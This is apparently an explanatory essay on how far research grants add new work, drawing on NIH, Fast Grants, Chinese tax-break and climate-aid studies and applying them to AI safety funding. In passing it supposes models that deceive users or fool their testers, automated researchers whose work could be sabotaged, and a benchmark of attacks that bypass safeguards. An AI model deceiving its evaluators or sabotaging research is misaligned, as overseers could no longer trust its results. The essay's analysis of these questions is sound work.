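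Myers studied about 140,000 potential applicants and more than 20 million possible pairs of a scientist and a call. Scientists applied in roughly one in 1,800 of these pairs. Both money and similarity made an application more likely, but similarity mattered far more. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. In the analyses that Myers put on a common scale, a typical difference in similarity changed the probability of applying three to nine times as much as a typical difference in the money on offer.

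The targeted calls were not especially good at attracting newcomers either. In the sample Myers used to study the results of grants, about 20% of applications to targeted calls came from "new investigators", roughly the NIH's term for scientists who have not yet held one of its major research grants, compared with 26% in the ordinary competitions. The comparison does not adjust for subject, so the difference may partly reflect the topics the NIH chose, but it does not support the idea that calls tend to attract outsiders.

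Myers used these choices to estimate how much extra money makes up for a given amount of extra change. This was possible because the calls differed in both money and similarity to a scientist's earlier work. Myers concludes that inducing even a small change of direction takes a substantial amount of expected funding. According to the online appendix to the published paper, the NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding for an average next project to make a scientist indifferent between it and one that is a standard deviation closer to her earlier work.

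A standard deviation is a fairly short distance between research topics. In Myers's example, a scientist's last study tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. An average move, and moves one standard deviation either side of it, would all keep the scientist in virology: a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, a DNA vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV, and a method of monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

"Expected" funding means the size of the award multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder can quadruple it without making the award four times as large. A $2 million grant with a 10% chance of success is worth $200,000 in expectation. To reach $800,000, the funder could offer $8 million at the same odds, or keep the award at $2 million and raise the chance of success to 40%. A small foundation may find it easier to offer good odds, for instance by inviting a few researchers to apply instead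 of announcing an open competition. In a summary published before the final paper, Myers estimated that it would cost roughly $4 million to change a scientist's work by 30%, which is more than the NIH pays under any of its common grants. The final estimates may differ, so the fourfold ratio is safer to use than the dollar figure.

The estimate could be too high. If the NIH issues calls on subjects that scientists find dull or risky, part of the premium compensates them for that and would be necessary even if they knew the subject well. The staff's wish to fill gaps suggests that some calls were like this. The appendix acknowledges the problem, and the main analysis compares scientists' responses to many calls, adjusting for the year, the institute and the individual scientist, which reduces the bias but can't rule it out.

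A scientist may apply to a call and still do little of the research it describes, so Myers also followed the winners. He compared applicants whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. One institute might have money left for a proposal with a given score while another did not. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. For these researchers, the calls increased the amount of research and also changed its direction, at least judging by the words in their papers.

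Both effects faded after four to five years. The studies therefore count as new work under a short horizon, but the winners did not make the lasting change in what they study that stricter definitions of behavioral additionality require. Four years may be enough for a foundation that needs a particular set of experiments. A foundation that wants to build a permanent field has to keep paying, or find people whose direction is not yet fixed. Changing direction is hard largely because it means leaving a specialty, which first-year doctoral students have not yet acquired.

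Moving scientists to new topics does not seem to have lowered the standing of their work. In the version of Myers's analysis with the most controls, winning either a targeted or an ordinary grant raised the average impact factor of the journals a scientist published in by about 7%. (A journal's impact factor measures how often its articles are cited, and is a poor guide to any single paper.) Myers also suggests that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. This benefits the topic, but the benefit to science as a whole is less clear, because a more productive scientist would also have produced more on the subject she left.

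The money may also support research on a different subject. Azoulay and colleagues found that half of the additional patents from NIH funding concerned diseases other than the one the money was for. Myers reports that only 37% of the additional patents from the energy grants closely matched the topic the government had requested. A funder with a specific aim should therefore expect only part of the extra research to serve that aim, though the rest is not necessarily wasted.

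Researchers also stay where they are for reasons other than money. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* points to professional networks, through which scientists share expertise and data, and to practical matters such as whether reagents are available. It suggests that grants with some flexibility may help researchers pursue promising new directions. Myers was surprised that hardly any major funder pays directly for a change of direction. He knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus, since funders nearly always expect results and papers. A year's salary to learn a new subject, with no paper due at the end, would look unproductive if judged by gross output, but it could be among the most additional grants a foundation makes.

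These prices come from American biomedicine in the early 2000s and could differ in AI safety for two reasons. A machine-learning researcher who moves from image recognition to deception in language models can use much the same computers and programming skills, which makes $C(s)$ smaller. Her alternatives may also include a well-paid job at a technology company, which makes $V_0$ larger. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for the field, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

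### How a call changes the work of people it rejects

The comparisons so far have used rejected applicants to estimate what would have happened without the grant. But applying may itself have affected their research. They read the call, thought about its subject and spent weeks writing a proposal, and some found collaborators in the process. They may carry out part of the project anyway, or send the same proposal to another funder. Similarly, the greatest benefit of the New Zealand business scheme came from its application form.

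Ayoubi and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in 775 Swiss applications for grants that supported long-term projects across several disciplines. According to Heyard and Hottenrott's summary, competing for a grant led researchers to collaborate more with their co-applicants. The winners' papers received fewer citations on average than the losers'. Ayoubi and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of interdisciplinary work, and partly to the losers, who also published more because they had learned from writing the proposal or had found other money.

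This evidence casts doubt on the idea that losing applicants are a comparison group unaffected by the competition, but it does not prove that they were affected. People who apply together have usually decided they want to work together, and some would have done so without a competition. The comparison of citations also did not adjust for the other funding the losers received.

A little algebra shows what a comparison of winners and losers leaves out. Suppose that $n$ people apply to a call and $w$ of them win. Let $Y_W$ be the average amount of research on the topic that a winner goes on to do, $Y_L$ the average for a loser, and $Y_0$ the average that the same people would have done if the call had never existed. For simplicity, suppose that winners and losers are alike apart from the award. The total effect of the call on its applicants is

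$$w(Y_W - Y_L) + n(Y_L - Y_0)$$

The term $w(Y_W - Y_L)$ is the effect of the awards. The term $n(Y_L - Y_0)$ is the effect of applying, which the winners share because they wrote proposals too.

In an invented example, 25 people apply to a call for proposals on deception and 9 win. Each winner then spends 2 person-years on the subject and each loser spends 0.5, but without the call every applicant would have spent 0.2. Applying adds 0.3 person-years for each of the 25 applicants, or 7.5 in total, and winning adds another 1.5 for each of the 9 winners, or 13.5. The call therefore adds 21 person-years. A study that compared winners with losers would miss the 7.5 that came from applying, which is more than a third of the total.

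If the losers had done as much as the winners, the call would still have added 45 person-years (25 × 1.8), but the individual awards would have added nothing. The foundation would still have had to pay the awards, because people apply for the chance of winning, and hardly anyone would answer a second call from a funder known never to pay.

The same reasoning applies to the small NIH effect. Jacob and Lefgren measured the difference between winners and losers near the cutoff, which excludes anything both groups gained from preparing an application. Their result could therefore hold whether or not the prospect of NIH money leads thousands of scientists to plan better research. Their preferred explanation, that losers find other funders, is better supported, but the comparison at the cutoff alone cannot distinguish it from the possibility that applying helped both groups.

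Applying can also do harm. If each of the 25 applicants spends three weeks on a proposal, together they lose almost a year and a half of working time, and 16 of them receive no money. A rejection might also convince a newcomer that she isn't wanted in the field, in which case $Y_L$ could fall below $Y_0$. Applying is likely to have the best effect when the proposal is short, the reviewers send useful comments, and rejected applicants can take their ideas elsewhere.

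No published study appears to have followed the winners and losers of an AI safety call, so neither term of the formula has an estimate for that field. A foundation that reports only what its grantees published leaves out both $Y_L$ and $Y_0$. It could find $Y_L$ by looking up what its rejected applicants later wrote. $Y_0$ is harder to find because the people it concerns have all read the call by now.

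## When a grant makes research happen sooner or on a larger scale

Many projects would go ahead without a grant, but the researchers would start later, hire fewer people or attempt something easier. A grant to such a project is *partially additional*. Its effect is the difference between the project that took place and the one that would have taken place without the grant. A foundation has to estimate how much the project would have been delayed or scaled back, and what that difference is worth.

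### How often firms would have gone ahead anyway

The most detailed counts come from company research. The OECD's 2006 study of behavioral additionality covered five national programs that gave money directly to individual firms. Cunningham, Gök and Laredo (2012) compile the results in *The Impact of Direct Support to R&D and Innovation in Firms*. In most of the surveys, firms reported what they would have done without the money, but in the German survey they reported what the money had changed.

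| Program | Would have canceled | Later or slower | Smaller | Less ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 37% | 100% would have taken longer | 92% | 78% |
| Austria | 28% | 32% would have started later, 51% would have taken longer | 74% | 49% |
| Finland | 20% | – | 46% | 73% |
| Norway | 53% | 16% would have slowed down | – | – |
| Germany | – | 53% started sooner, 28% worked faster | 55% ran a larger project | 60% ran a more challenging project |

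(In their text, Cunningham and colleagues put the share of cancellations between 28% and 58%, but the figures in their own table run from 20% to 53%.)

The percentages in a row do not all describe the same firms. If 37% of the Australian firms would have canceled, 100% of them cannot have taken longer, so the later columns presumably cover only firms that would have gone ahead. That was the case in Austria. *Behavioural Additionality Effects of R&D-Subsidies* (Falk, 2004) analyzed a survey of applicants to the country's fund for industrial research. Firms that had never been rejected said whether, if they were, they would carry out the project unchanged, carry out a revised version or cancel it. Only the 57% that chose a revised version answered questions about dates and scale, so the 74% in the table is about 42% of all the firms.

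The Austrian survey also asked firms that had been through a rejection what they actually did:

| | What firms expected to do | What rejected firms did |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the project unchanged | 15% | 22% |
| Carried out a revised version | 57% | 47% |
| Canceled | 28% | 31% |
| *Of those with a revised version:* | | |
| Started later | 32% | 43% |
| Took longer | 51% | 61% |
| Worked on a smaller scale | 74% | 60% |
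| Lowered the technical demands | 49% | 40% |

Partial additionality was the most common outcome, but slightly more than half of the rejected firms either dropped their projects or carried them out unchanged. Firms expected to cut their projects more, and delay them less, than rejected firms actually did. The comparison is imperfect because the rejected projects may have been weaker to begin with, but it gives a foundation some reason to suspect that applicants underestimate delays.

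Rejected firms with fewer than 10 employees were also more likely to cancel the project (39%) than those with 100 to 249 (13%). A small research nonprofit probably resembles the smallest firms, since it has little money of its own. It may also have to wait for another funder, which the Austrian firms seldom did. In the hypothetical case, 61% said they would look for other public support, but only about a quarter of the rejected firms that did not cancel their projects had looked for it.

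### What recipients of Fast Grants said

Fast Grants was an emergency program meant to speed up COVID-19 research. It began in April 2020 with an application form that took less than 30 minutes to complete, and it made its first awards within 48 hours. The NIH says it typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application. By the end of the year, Fast Grants had raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants.

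*What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), by Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu in the online magazine Future, reports how much recipients said the grant accelerated their work. Of those who replied, 32% said "a few months", and 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant.

The organizers did not fully trust the 64% figure, partly because recipients may flatter a funder. They also thought it quite possible that most of these scientists would have found the money eventually. Their best guess was that the program brought some quite important work forward by perhaps six months. The recipients' answers are compatible with that guess if the recipients had a shorter period in mind than the organizers did.

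The eligibility rules also favored acceleration over a change of direction, because applicants had to run their own laboratories and already be working on COVID-19. But a laboratory already studying the virus could still lack money for a particular experiment. The Yale team behind SalivaDirect, a saliva test for the virus, could not get timely funding from the university's School of Public Health, although Yale had an endowment of more than $30 billion.

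Fast funding did not help when something else was delaying a project. Fast Grants funded several trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them. The time a grant saves is therefore how much earlier the research finishes, which can be much less than the time saved on the funding decision.

A faster funding decision can still save a lot of time. According to IFP's *How the NSF moved faster than the NIH*, a typical US federal science grant takes 9 to 12 months of review, while two special programs at the National Science Foundation usually provide money in less than a month. In AI safety, some funders take months to decide and others take days, according to *Find funding, fast* by Manifund, a funder that advertises its own speed. A laboratory could gain most of the time saved if it would otherwise sit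 idle until the money arrived, but almost none if it would have used its reserves in the meantime.

A grant can also bring research forward by helping people start sooner. In February 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes many small AI safety grants, awarded $10,800 for a scholarship and relief from teaching so that the recipient could finish a master's thesis and begin safety research. Three months later it awarded $50,000 to pilot a program that would nudge promising people to get into AI safety faster. Both grants were meant to produce an earlier start, so they could be worthwhile even if the people they helped would have entered the field anyway.

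### What the time is worth

Suppose a result brings a steady benefit $b$ per year until something better replaces it at date $T$. If the result is ready at date $t$, its total benefit is $b(T-t)$. If it is ready $d$ years later, the total is $b(T-t-d)$. The gain from having it sooner is the difference:

$$b(T-t) - b(T-t-d) = bd$$

The dates cancel out, so a foundation can use this formula without knowing when the result will become obsolete, as long as the delayed version would have arrived before then.

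In a hypothetical example, a test for deception saves AI developers $200,000 a year and stays useful for four years. A grant that makes the test available six months sooner is worth $100,000. If nobody would have built the test without the grant, the grant is worth $800,000. Speeding up the test is worth more if other research builds on it, because that research may also come sooner.

Other results matter only if they are ready before a particular event, such as the release of the first model that can reliably fool its testers. Suppose nobody knows when this will happen, but the risk of it is constant, at a rate of $h$ per year. Statisticians call $h$ the *hazard*. The probability that the event has not happened by time $t$ is $e^{-ht}$, so a result that is worth $V$ if it arrives in time has an expected value of $Ve^{-ht}$. Bringing it forward from $t+d$ to $t$ is worth

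$$Ve^{-ht} - Ve^{-h(t+d)} = Ve^{-ht}(1-e^{-hd})$$

With a hazard of 0.2, the event has about an 18% chance of happening in any given year. If the grant makes the result ready in one year instead of a year and a half, then $t = 1$ and $d = 0.5$, and the gain is 0.819 × 0.095, or about 7.8% of $V$. If the result would never have existed without the grant, the gain is 81.9% of $V$. The difference, 74.1% of $V$, is the expected value of getting the result six months later without the grant.

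Dividing the first gain by the second gives $1-e^{-hd}$, which is close to $h$ times $d$ when both are small. With this hazard, speeding up research by six months is worth a little under a tenth as much as funding new work, whatever the value of $t$. It can still be worth funding if it is cheap. If the $10,800 grant brought the recipient's research forward by six months, it was as good value as paying about $113,000 for the same research when it would otherwise never have happened.

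In this model, the gain from finishing sooner rises with the hazard only up to a point, because when the hazard is very high, the event will probably happen before even the faster version is ready. For a result that arrives after one year instead of a year and a half, the gain peaks at 14.8% of $V$, when the hazard is about 0.81 per year.

When the release date is known, the value of speeding up a test depends on whether doing so delivers the result in time. If a developer is certain to release its model in 15 months, a grant that moves a test from month 18 to month 12 gains all of $V$. Moving it from month 12 to month 6 gains nothing, unless the developer needs the extra time to act on the result. A funder should find out the release date before paying to speed up such a test.

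### How earlier work can become extra work

A team that finishes one project sooner can start the next one sooner, so over several years acceleration can lead to extra research.

Suppose a team of four has secure salaries and a long list of one-year projects. Without a grant, it would spend the next six months teaching and writing proposals before starting the first project. With a grant, it starts today. After five years it has finished five projects instead of four and a half, so the grant has added half a project, or two person-years of research. The added work is the second half of the fifth project, which the foundation did not fund and may never hear about.

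The same applies to the student who teaches less. If the student begins safety research six months earlier because of the grant and leaves the field on the same date as they would have without it, the field gains six months of research and the university loses some teaching.

A grant that makes research happen sooner adds to the total amount of research only if people would otherwise have been idle or doing less useful tasks, or if it lets them work faster. The two researchers in the earlier example postponed other projects to study deception sooner, so they changed the order of their work without increasing the total.

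Applying for money is the most obvious of those tasks. In the survey of Fast Grants recipients, 57% said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications, which is at least three months a year for a full-time researcher. A funder with a short form could save researchers some of that time, provided they don't use it to apply to more funders.

To do the extra work, the laboratory must also keep its team together and have money for the next project. Otherwise it just runs out of funding six months earlier.

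Nobody seems to have measured the queue effect directly for research grants. The closest evidence is from Falk's survey, in which 43% of firms said the subsidized work had led to further projects based directly on it. But a project can lead to another without having saved any time. Roughly the same share said the subsidized project had grown out of an earlier one, so some of these chains were under way before the subsidy.

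### What a larger project adds

For scaled-up work, the foundation has to compare the larger project with the smaller one that would have taken place. If $f(n)$ is the value of what $n$ researchers can produce, a grant that raises the number from $n_0$ to $n_1$ adds

$$f(n_1) - f(n_0)$$

The knowledge a project produces is seldom proportional to the number of people working on it, because researchers usually do the most useful part first. For example, suppose a model deceives its users in 20% of situations of a certain kind, and a laboratory estimates this rate from a random sample of test scenarios. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is 4 percentage points with 100 scenarios, 2 with 400, and 1 with 1,600. A grant that pays for the last 1,200 scenarios provides most of the data but adds only a small part of the knowledge.

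Returns can also increase with size if a project has to reach some minimum before it is useful. Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether a new model, which deceives in 15% of situations, is more honest than the old one, which deceives in 20%. By the usual statistical standards, it needs about 900 scenarios for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 200 for each, it would miss the difference about three times in four. A grant that raises the number from 200 to 900 is nominally an increase in scale, but in practice it produces a new result.

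Some evidence from companies fits this idea of a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2005 study by González and colleagues on firms that did no innovation work. A subsidy of less than 10% of the research costs could have led almost half of the large firms to begin, and a subsidy of up to 40% could have done the same for one in three of the small ones. Small firms often need a larger share of the cost covered before they can start.

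Past the threshold, more public money can add less. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work by Guellec and van Pottelsberghe, who found that government and company spending on research in OECD countries reinforced each other up to a subsidy rate of about 10%. Above 20%, public money replaced private money. These percentages describe whole economies, so they are of little use for setting the size of a single grant. But they suggest that a funder should ask for the smallest version of a project that would still work, then judge each addition separately.

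A grant that increases the scale of research may only make it happen sooner. If a grant pays for a second researcher and a study takes one year instead of two, the same study would have been finished a year later without the grant. The foundation can count either the extra researcher or the year gained, but not both.

### When AI systems could do the work later

The counterfactual may also include research done by AI systems. If an AI system would have produced the same result two years later, the grant only accelerated the study, even if no person would otherwise have carried it out.

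The deadline formula extends to this case. Let $p$ be the probability that AI systems would eventually produce the result without the grant, and $a$ the number of years by which they would be later. The value of the grant is then

$$Ve^{-ht}(1-pe^{-ha})$$

With the same hazard of 0.2 and a result that is ready in one year, the grant is worth 81.9% of $V$ if AI systems would never do the work. It is worth 27.0% if they would certainly do it two years later, and 54.4% if there is a 50% chance that they would do it then and otherwise they never would.

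For some research, $p$ may already be high and $a$ short. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built agents from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and sent it to a separate program for scoring. Then they tried again, with access to one another's results. For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not seen.

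Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for one of seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a researcher received $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, excluding the cost of training the models, and one researcher's full eight hours cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

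Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The human researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents could revise theirs all day. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the model and preserved its general abilities, so the agents had little competition. Human researchers who could run experiments for a month would probably have done much better.

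The results still matter for a foundation considering paying people to devise training methods for faults with good public benchmarks. Agents could now do some of that work within days of somebody deciding to run them, so a grant for it may only make it happen sooner. But even research that costs $4 an hour needs somebody who wants the answer, and a fault that interests no developer could go uncorrected for years.

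Much of AI safety has no benchmark for an agent to aim at. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Even an AI system that isn't sabotaging the work could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The paper argues for this claim but does not measure it. If it is right, $p$ should stay low for such research, because $p$ must count only results that people can rely on.

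Chen and colleagues think their findings support a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. If work is divided this way, a grant to build the first good benchmark for a neglected fault is more likely to fund new work than a grant to correct a fault that already has a benchmark. Such a grant may also become more valuable as agents improve, because they can then use the benchmark.

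The formula also assumes that the dangerous event and the arrival of capable AI researchers are unrelated. They may well happen at the same time, because the same advance could produce both. In that case the automated version of a study would arrive too late to help, and the human version would keep nearly all of its value as new work. This applies above all to research on checking automated researchers' work, which people need before they start to depend on those researchers.

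## When existing work is given a new label

Unlike accelerated or scaled-up work, relabeled work differs only in its description from what researchers would have done without the funding. A funder that reads titles and abstracts can therefore see a full set of results on its topic even if its money changed none of the experiments.

A new label for existing work may well be accurate. A laboratory that studies robustness may have produced evidence about deception for years and noticed the connection only when it read a funding call. Other labels are exaggerated, and some are false. Whether a label fits is therefore a separate question from whether the work would have happened anyway. Most published measurements assess whether the label fits, which limits their use to a research funder.

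### Why relabeling pays

Changing topic is expensive, as Myers found in biomedicine, but a researcher can change a description in a few days. In his model, a scientist who changes her work to suit a call can expect $qF - C(s)$, her chance of winning times the value of the grant, minus the cost of the change. Suppose that she could also submit the project she had already planned, with a new description. Let $q_r$ be her chance of winning with it and $c_r$ the cost of rewriting it, including any risk to her reputation. She does better by relabeling if

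$$(q - q_r)F < C(s) - c_r$$

The left side is the expected funding she loses because the old project fits the call less well, and the right side is what she saves by not changing her research.

In an invented example, a grant is worth $400,000 to a researcher. Changing her topic would cost her $100,000, while rewriting the description of her existing project would cost $5,000. With a 30% chance of winning, the changed project has an expected value of $20,000 after costs. The relabeled project has only a 20% chance, but its expected value is $75,000. Changing topic would be the better choice only if the relabeled project's chance fell below about 6%.

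A broad call keeps $q_r$ high. Almost any project that makes a model more accurate can be labeled "trustworthy AI", and a reviewer would struggle to object. A call for tests that distinguish a lie from a mistake leaves less room for relabeling. A Chinese government tax break for high-technology firms had the same problem as a broad call. It was officially open only to selected industries, but *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the definitions were so broad and vague that they were not much of an obstacle.

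### From a new title to a new question

Suppose a laboratory has planned a one-year project on wrong answers. It will train a small program, called a probe, to read a language model's internal activity and predict whether the model's answer to a medical question is correct. Then a foundation announces a call for research on deception.

The smallest change a laboratory can make is to the title. For example, "Detecting Errors in Medical Answers" becomes "Detecting Deception in Medical Answers". The experiments stay the same, and the new title is misleading because a model can be wrong without deceiving anyone.

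The laboratory can also write a new motivation. It might argue in the introduction that a model could one day conceal information, and that a probe for errors is a first step toward detecting this. The argument may be good, and may even be why some readers find the paper useful, but the research is still what the laboratory had planned.

The grant begins to affect the research if the laboratory adds an experiment. It might spend an extra month instructing the model to lie and checking whether the probe detects the lies. That month is value additionality, but the twelve months of planned work are still relabeled.

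Finally, the laboratory can change the research question to whether a probe can distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that knows it but gives a different answer. It would then need models whose knowledge it can establish independently. A probe that detects errors perfectly could still fail this test.

Work is merely relabeled if the laboratory would have done all of the same research anyway. It is redirected if the new question determines the design of the whole project. A rough test is to compare the paper, leaving out its title, abstract and introduction, with the original plan. If they match, the work is relabeled. If deleting one experiment would restore the planned paper, the work is relabeled with an addition. If no deletion would restore it, the laboratory has changed direction.

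### Office costs reported as research

The Chinese tax break, called InnoCom, provides the best measurement of relabeling because it had a sharp threshold. Qualifying firms paid 15% income tax instead of the 25% that became the standard rate in 2008. To qualify, a firm had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development, which from 2008 was 3% for large firms, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones. A firm could pay the lower rate on all its profits, but only if it reached its threshold.

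Chen and colleagues examined tax records for about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year. Firms' reported research spending bunched at the threshold for their size. Large foreign-owned firms had low tax rates before 2008, so they had little reason to join the program, and they did not bunch until the reform took those rates away. The tax cut therefore very likely raised reported research spending, though the bunching alone can't show whether firms did more research.

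Under Chinese accounting rules, firms report research as part of their administrative expenses, together with office salaries, travel and equipment. Other administrative expenses dropped sharply at each threshold of research spending that qualified firms for a tax cut. A firm that really does more research has no obvious reason to spend less on its offices at exactly that point. For large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Firms showed no similar drop at the thresholds for firms of other sizes, and Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms manipulated their sales figures or other costs.

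The drop is not itself an estimate of relabeling, because firms chose whether to take part. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm weighs real research against the cost of misreporting. They define the relabeled share as

$$\delta = \frac{\text{reported research} - \text{real research}}{\text{reported research}}$$

The estimates come from a model fitted to large firms, which do more than 80% of the research. Among firms that responded to the tax cut, relabeling accounted for an average of 24.2% of reported research. The share was 4.3% for a firm at the 10th percentile and 42.3% for one at the 90th. Firms with poor research opportunities relabeled the most. The cost of relabeling, including the risk of punishment, averaged 9.8% of what firms saved by not doing the research.

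Real research also rose, by 16.4% at the median firm. A funder that finds some relabeling should therefore not conclude that its call had no effect.

The drop in office costs could have innocent explanations. Firms may have cut these costs to pay for research, or begun to correctly record research that they had previously booked as administration. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that a quarter of the drop was real, and their other estimates hardly changed. But if most of the drop was real, the 24.2% estimate is too high.

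The percentage doesn't apply to research grants in any case, because these firms reported travel and office salaries as research, whereas a laboratory reports one kind of research as another. Grants also seldom have a numerical threshold that would reveal relabeling. If a laboratory publishes fewer papers on robustness as it publishes more on deception, it may have relabeled its work or changed direction, and the paper counts would be the same in both cases.

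In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a larger tax cut produced more real research but also raised the relabeled share. They also compared InnoCom with an ordinary tax credit open to every firm. The credit was a much cheaper way to get real research if nobody relabeled, but a more expensive one if firms relabeled as much as they did under InnoCom. They argue that relabeling would be easier under a credit, because the tax office would have to spread its audits over many more firms. Similarly, a foundation with one program officer might get less relabeling if she follows ten grants closely than if she spreads her attention over a hundred.

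### Aid projects marked as climate projects

Governments also relabel their own spending. In 1998 the OECD's committee of aid donors introduced a "Rio marker" for projects that help reduce greenhouse gases. Donors apply the marker themselves, and voters who care about the climate may want to see it on many projects.

Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, checked the marker against descriptions of 636,962 aid projects by 21 donors from 1995 to 2008. They searched for keywords, read the results and rechecked every disagreement with the donors. To be generous, they also accepted projects that help countries adapt to climate change, which the marker did not officially cover.

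| Projects that donors marked as climate-related | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly related to climate change | 4,321 | 41% |
| Description too thin to judge | 2,867 | 28% |
| Clearly unrelated | 3,226 | 31% |
| **Total** | **10,414** | **100%** |

The unrelated projects included a Belgian festival of films about love, Spanish money for park guards' uniforms in Central America, and an American project on the calls of savannah elephants.

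Some of these are surely mistakes. Several donors seem to have marked anything environmental, and the official guidance was confusing. To look for a political motive, Michaelowa and Michaelowa tested whether politics predicted use of the marker after accounting for a project's content. When green parties' share of seats in parliament rose by one percentage point, the share of projects marked rose by about 0.1 points, which is not negligible given that donors marked only 1.6% of all projects. Left-wing governments marked fewer unrelated projects, perhaps because they ran more real ones. The models explained at most about 15% of the variation, so politics accounted for only part of the marking. In the published article, Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2011) again found that government ideology and voters' environmental preferences influenced the marking.

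Later checks have found the labels no more reliable. In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues re-evaluated all 5,200 projects that donors reported as related to adaptation for 2012. They judged the data "almost entirely unreliable" and blamed the lack of independent quality control. A research funder that lets grantees choose their own keywords also lacks this control.

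These studies compare a label with a project's content, so they do not establish what would have happened otherwise. A solar power station can be correctly labeled and still add nothing if the donor had planned to build it for other reasons. Devex's *Study highlights rise in ‘climate finance’ for non-climate projects* describes an analysis that comes closer to this question, which found that rich countries increasingly claim climate finance for projects that were going ahead anyway. Since 2009, funding for projects in which climate was not the main motive had risen tenfold, while funding for those in which it was the principal objective had risen by 200%. Even so, a secondary motive can change a project. For example, a donor building a road for trade might raise it by a meter because of floods.

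### How scientists describe their own adaptation

Interviews can reveal what researchers were trying to do, which tax records and project descriptions can't. For *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) interviewed experimental physicists at universities in Australia and Germany. Shrinking university budgets had made them more dependent on outside money, and they had developed strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research. These strategies differed between the two countries, which had different funding conditions, and between top scientists and the rest.

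Laudel found that adapting to funders affected the content of research, including its quality, which is evidence against the cynical view that scientists only change the wording. Laudel's later handbook chapter, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (2023), describes four kinds of response: trying to change the funding environment, finding ways to acquire money, finding ways to use it, and adapting the content of research. A physicist who describes her planned experiment differently is acquiring money, but if she plans a different experiment, she is adapting content.

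*Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compares how two groups of biomedical researchers at one Danish university chose their research problems. One group had gained from privately funded centers and the other had lost out. This paper too reports considerable pressure to adapt research to funding.

Interviews are useful for studying motives and strategies, but they are a poor way to find out how common relabeling is. The samples are small, and a scientist may not want to admit that she renamed an old project, or may misremember the new motivation as the original one. Interviewers would get better evidence by asking to see the plan from before the funding call.

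### Safety benchmarks and general capability

The best-known argument about misleading labels in AI safety comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024). In *Safetywashing*, they argued that many safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, mostly measure how capable a model is in general. A developer could then engage in what they call *safetywashing* by training a larger model and presenting its higher safety scores as progress on safety.

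They tested 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and combined the results into one capability score per model:

$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$, adjusted so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, chooses the weights $w_j$ so that the single score captures as much of the differences between models as possible, in this case about 71%.

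Ren and colleagues then compared the ranking of models by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 82% |
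| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33% |
| GCG attacks | Resisting an automated method of bypassing safeguards | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this standard, TruthfulQA measured general ability as much as the benchmarks designed to measure it. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability.

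Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one cause of safetywashing, since researchers may describe capability research as safety research to appeal to funders. They also name association, since work by a well-known safety team often counts as safety research by default, even if it would look like ordinary capability research under other authors' names. Both explanations are plausible, but they measured benchmarks and have no data on grants. Their "around half" is also a share of the benchmarks they chose, which excluded areas without established benchmarks, such as transparency.

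The correlations were measured on models from 2024 and earlier, and they can change. Ren and colleagues suspect that some older robustness tests measured something distinct from capability until models improved. They therefore recommend that developers report how new safety benchmarks correlate with capability and regularly reassess the old ones.

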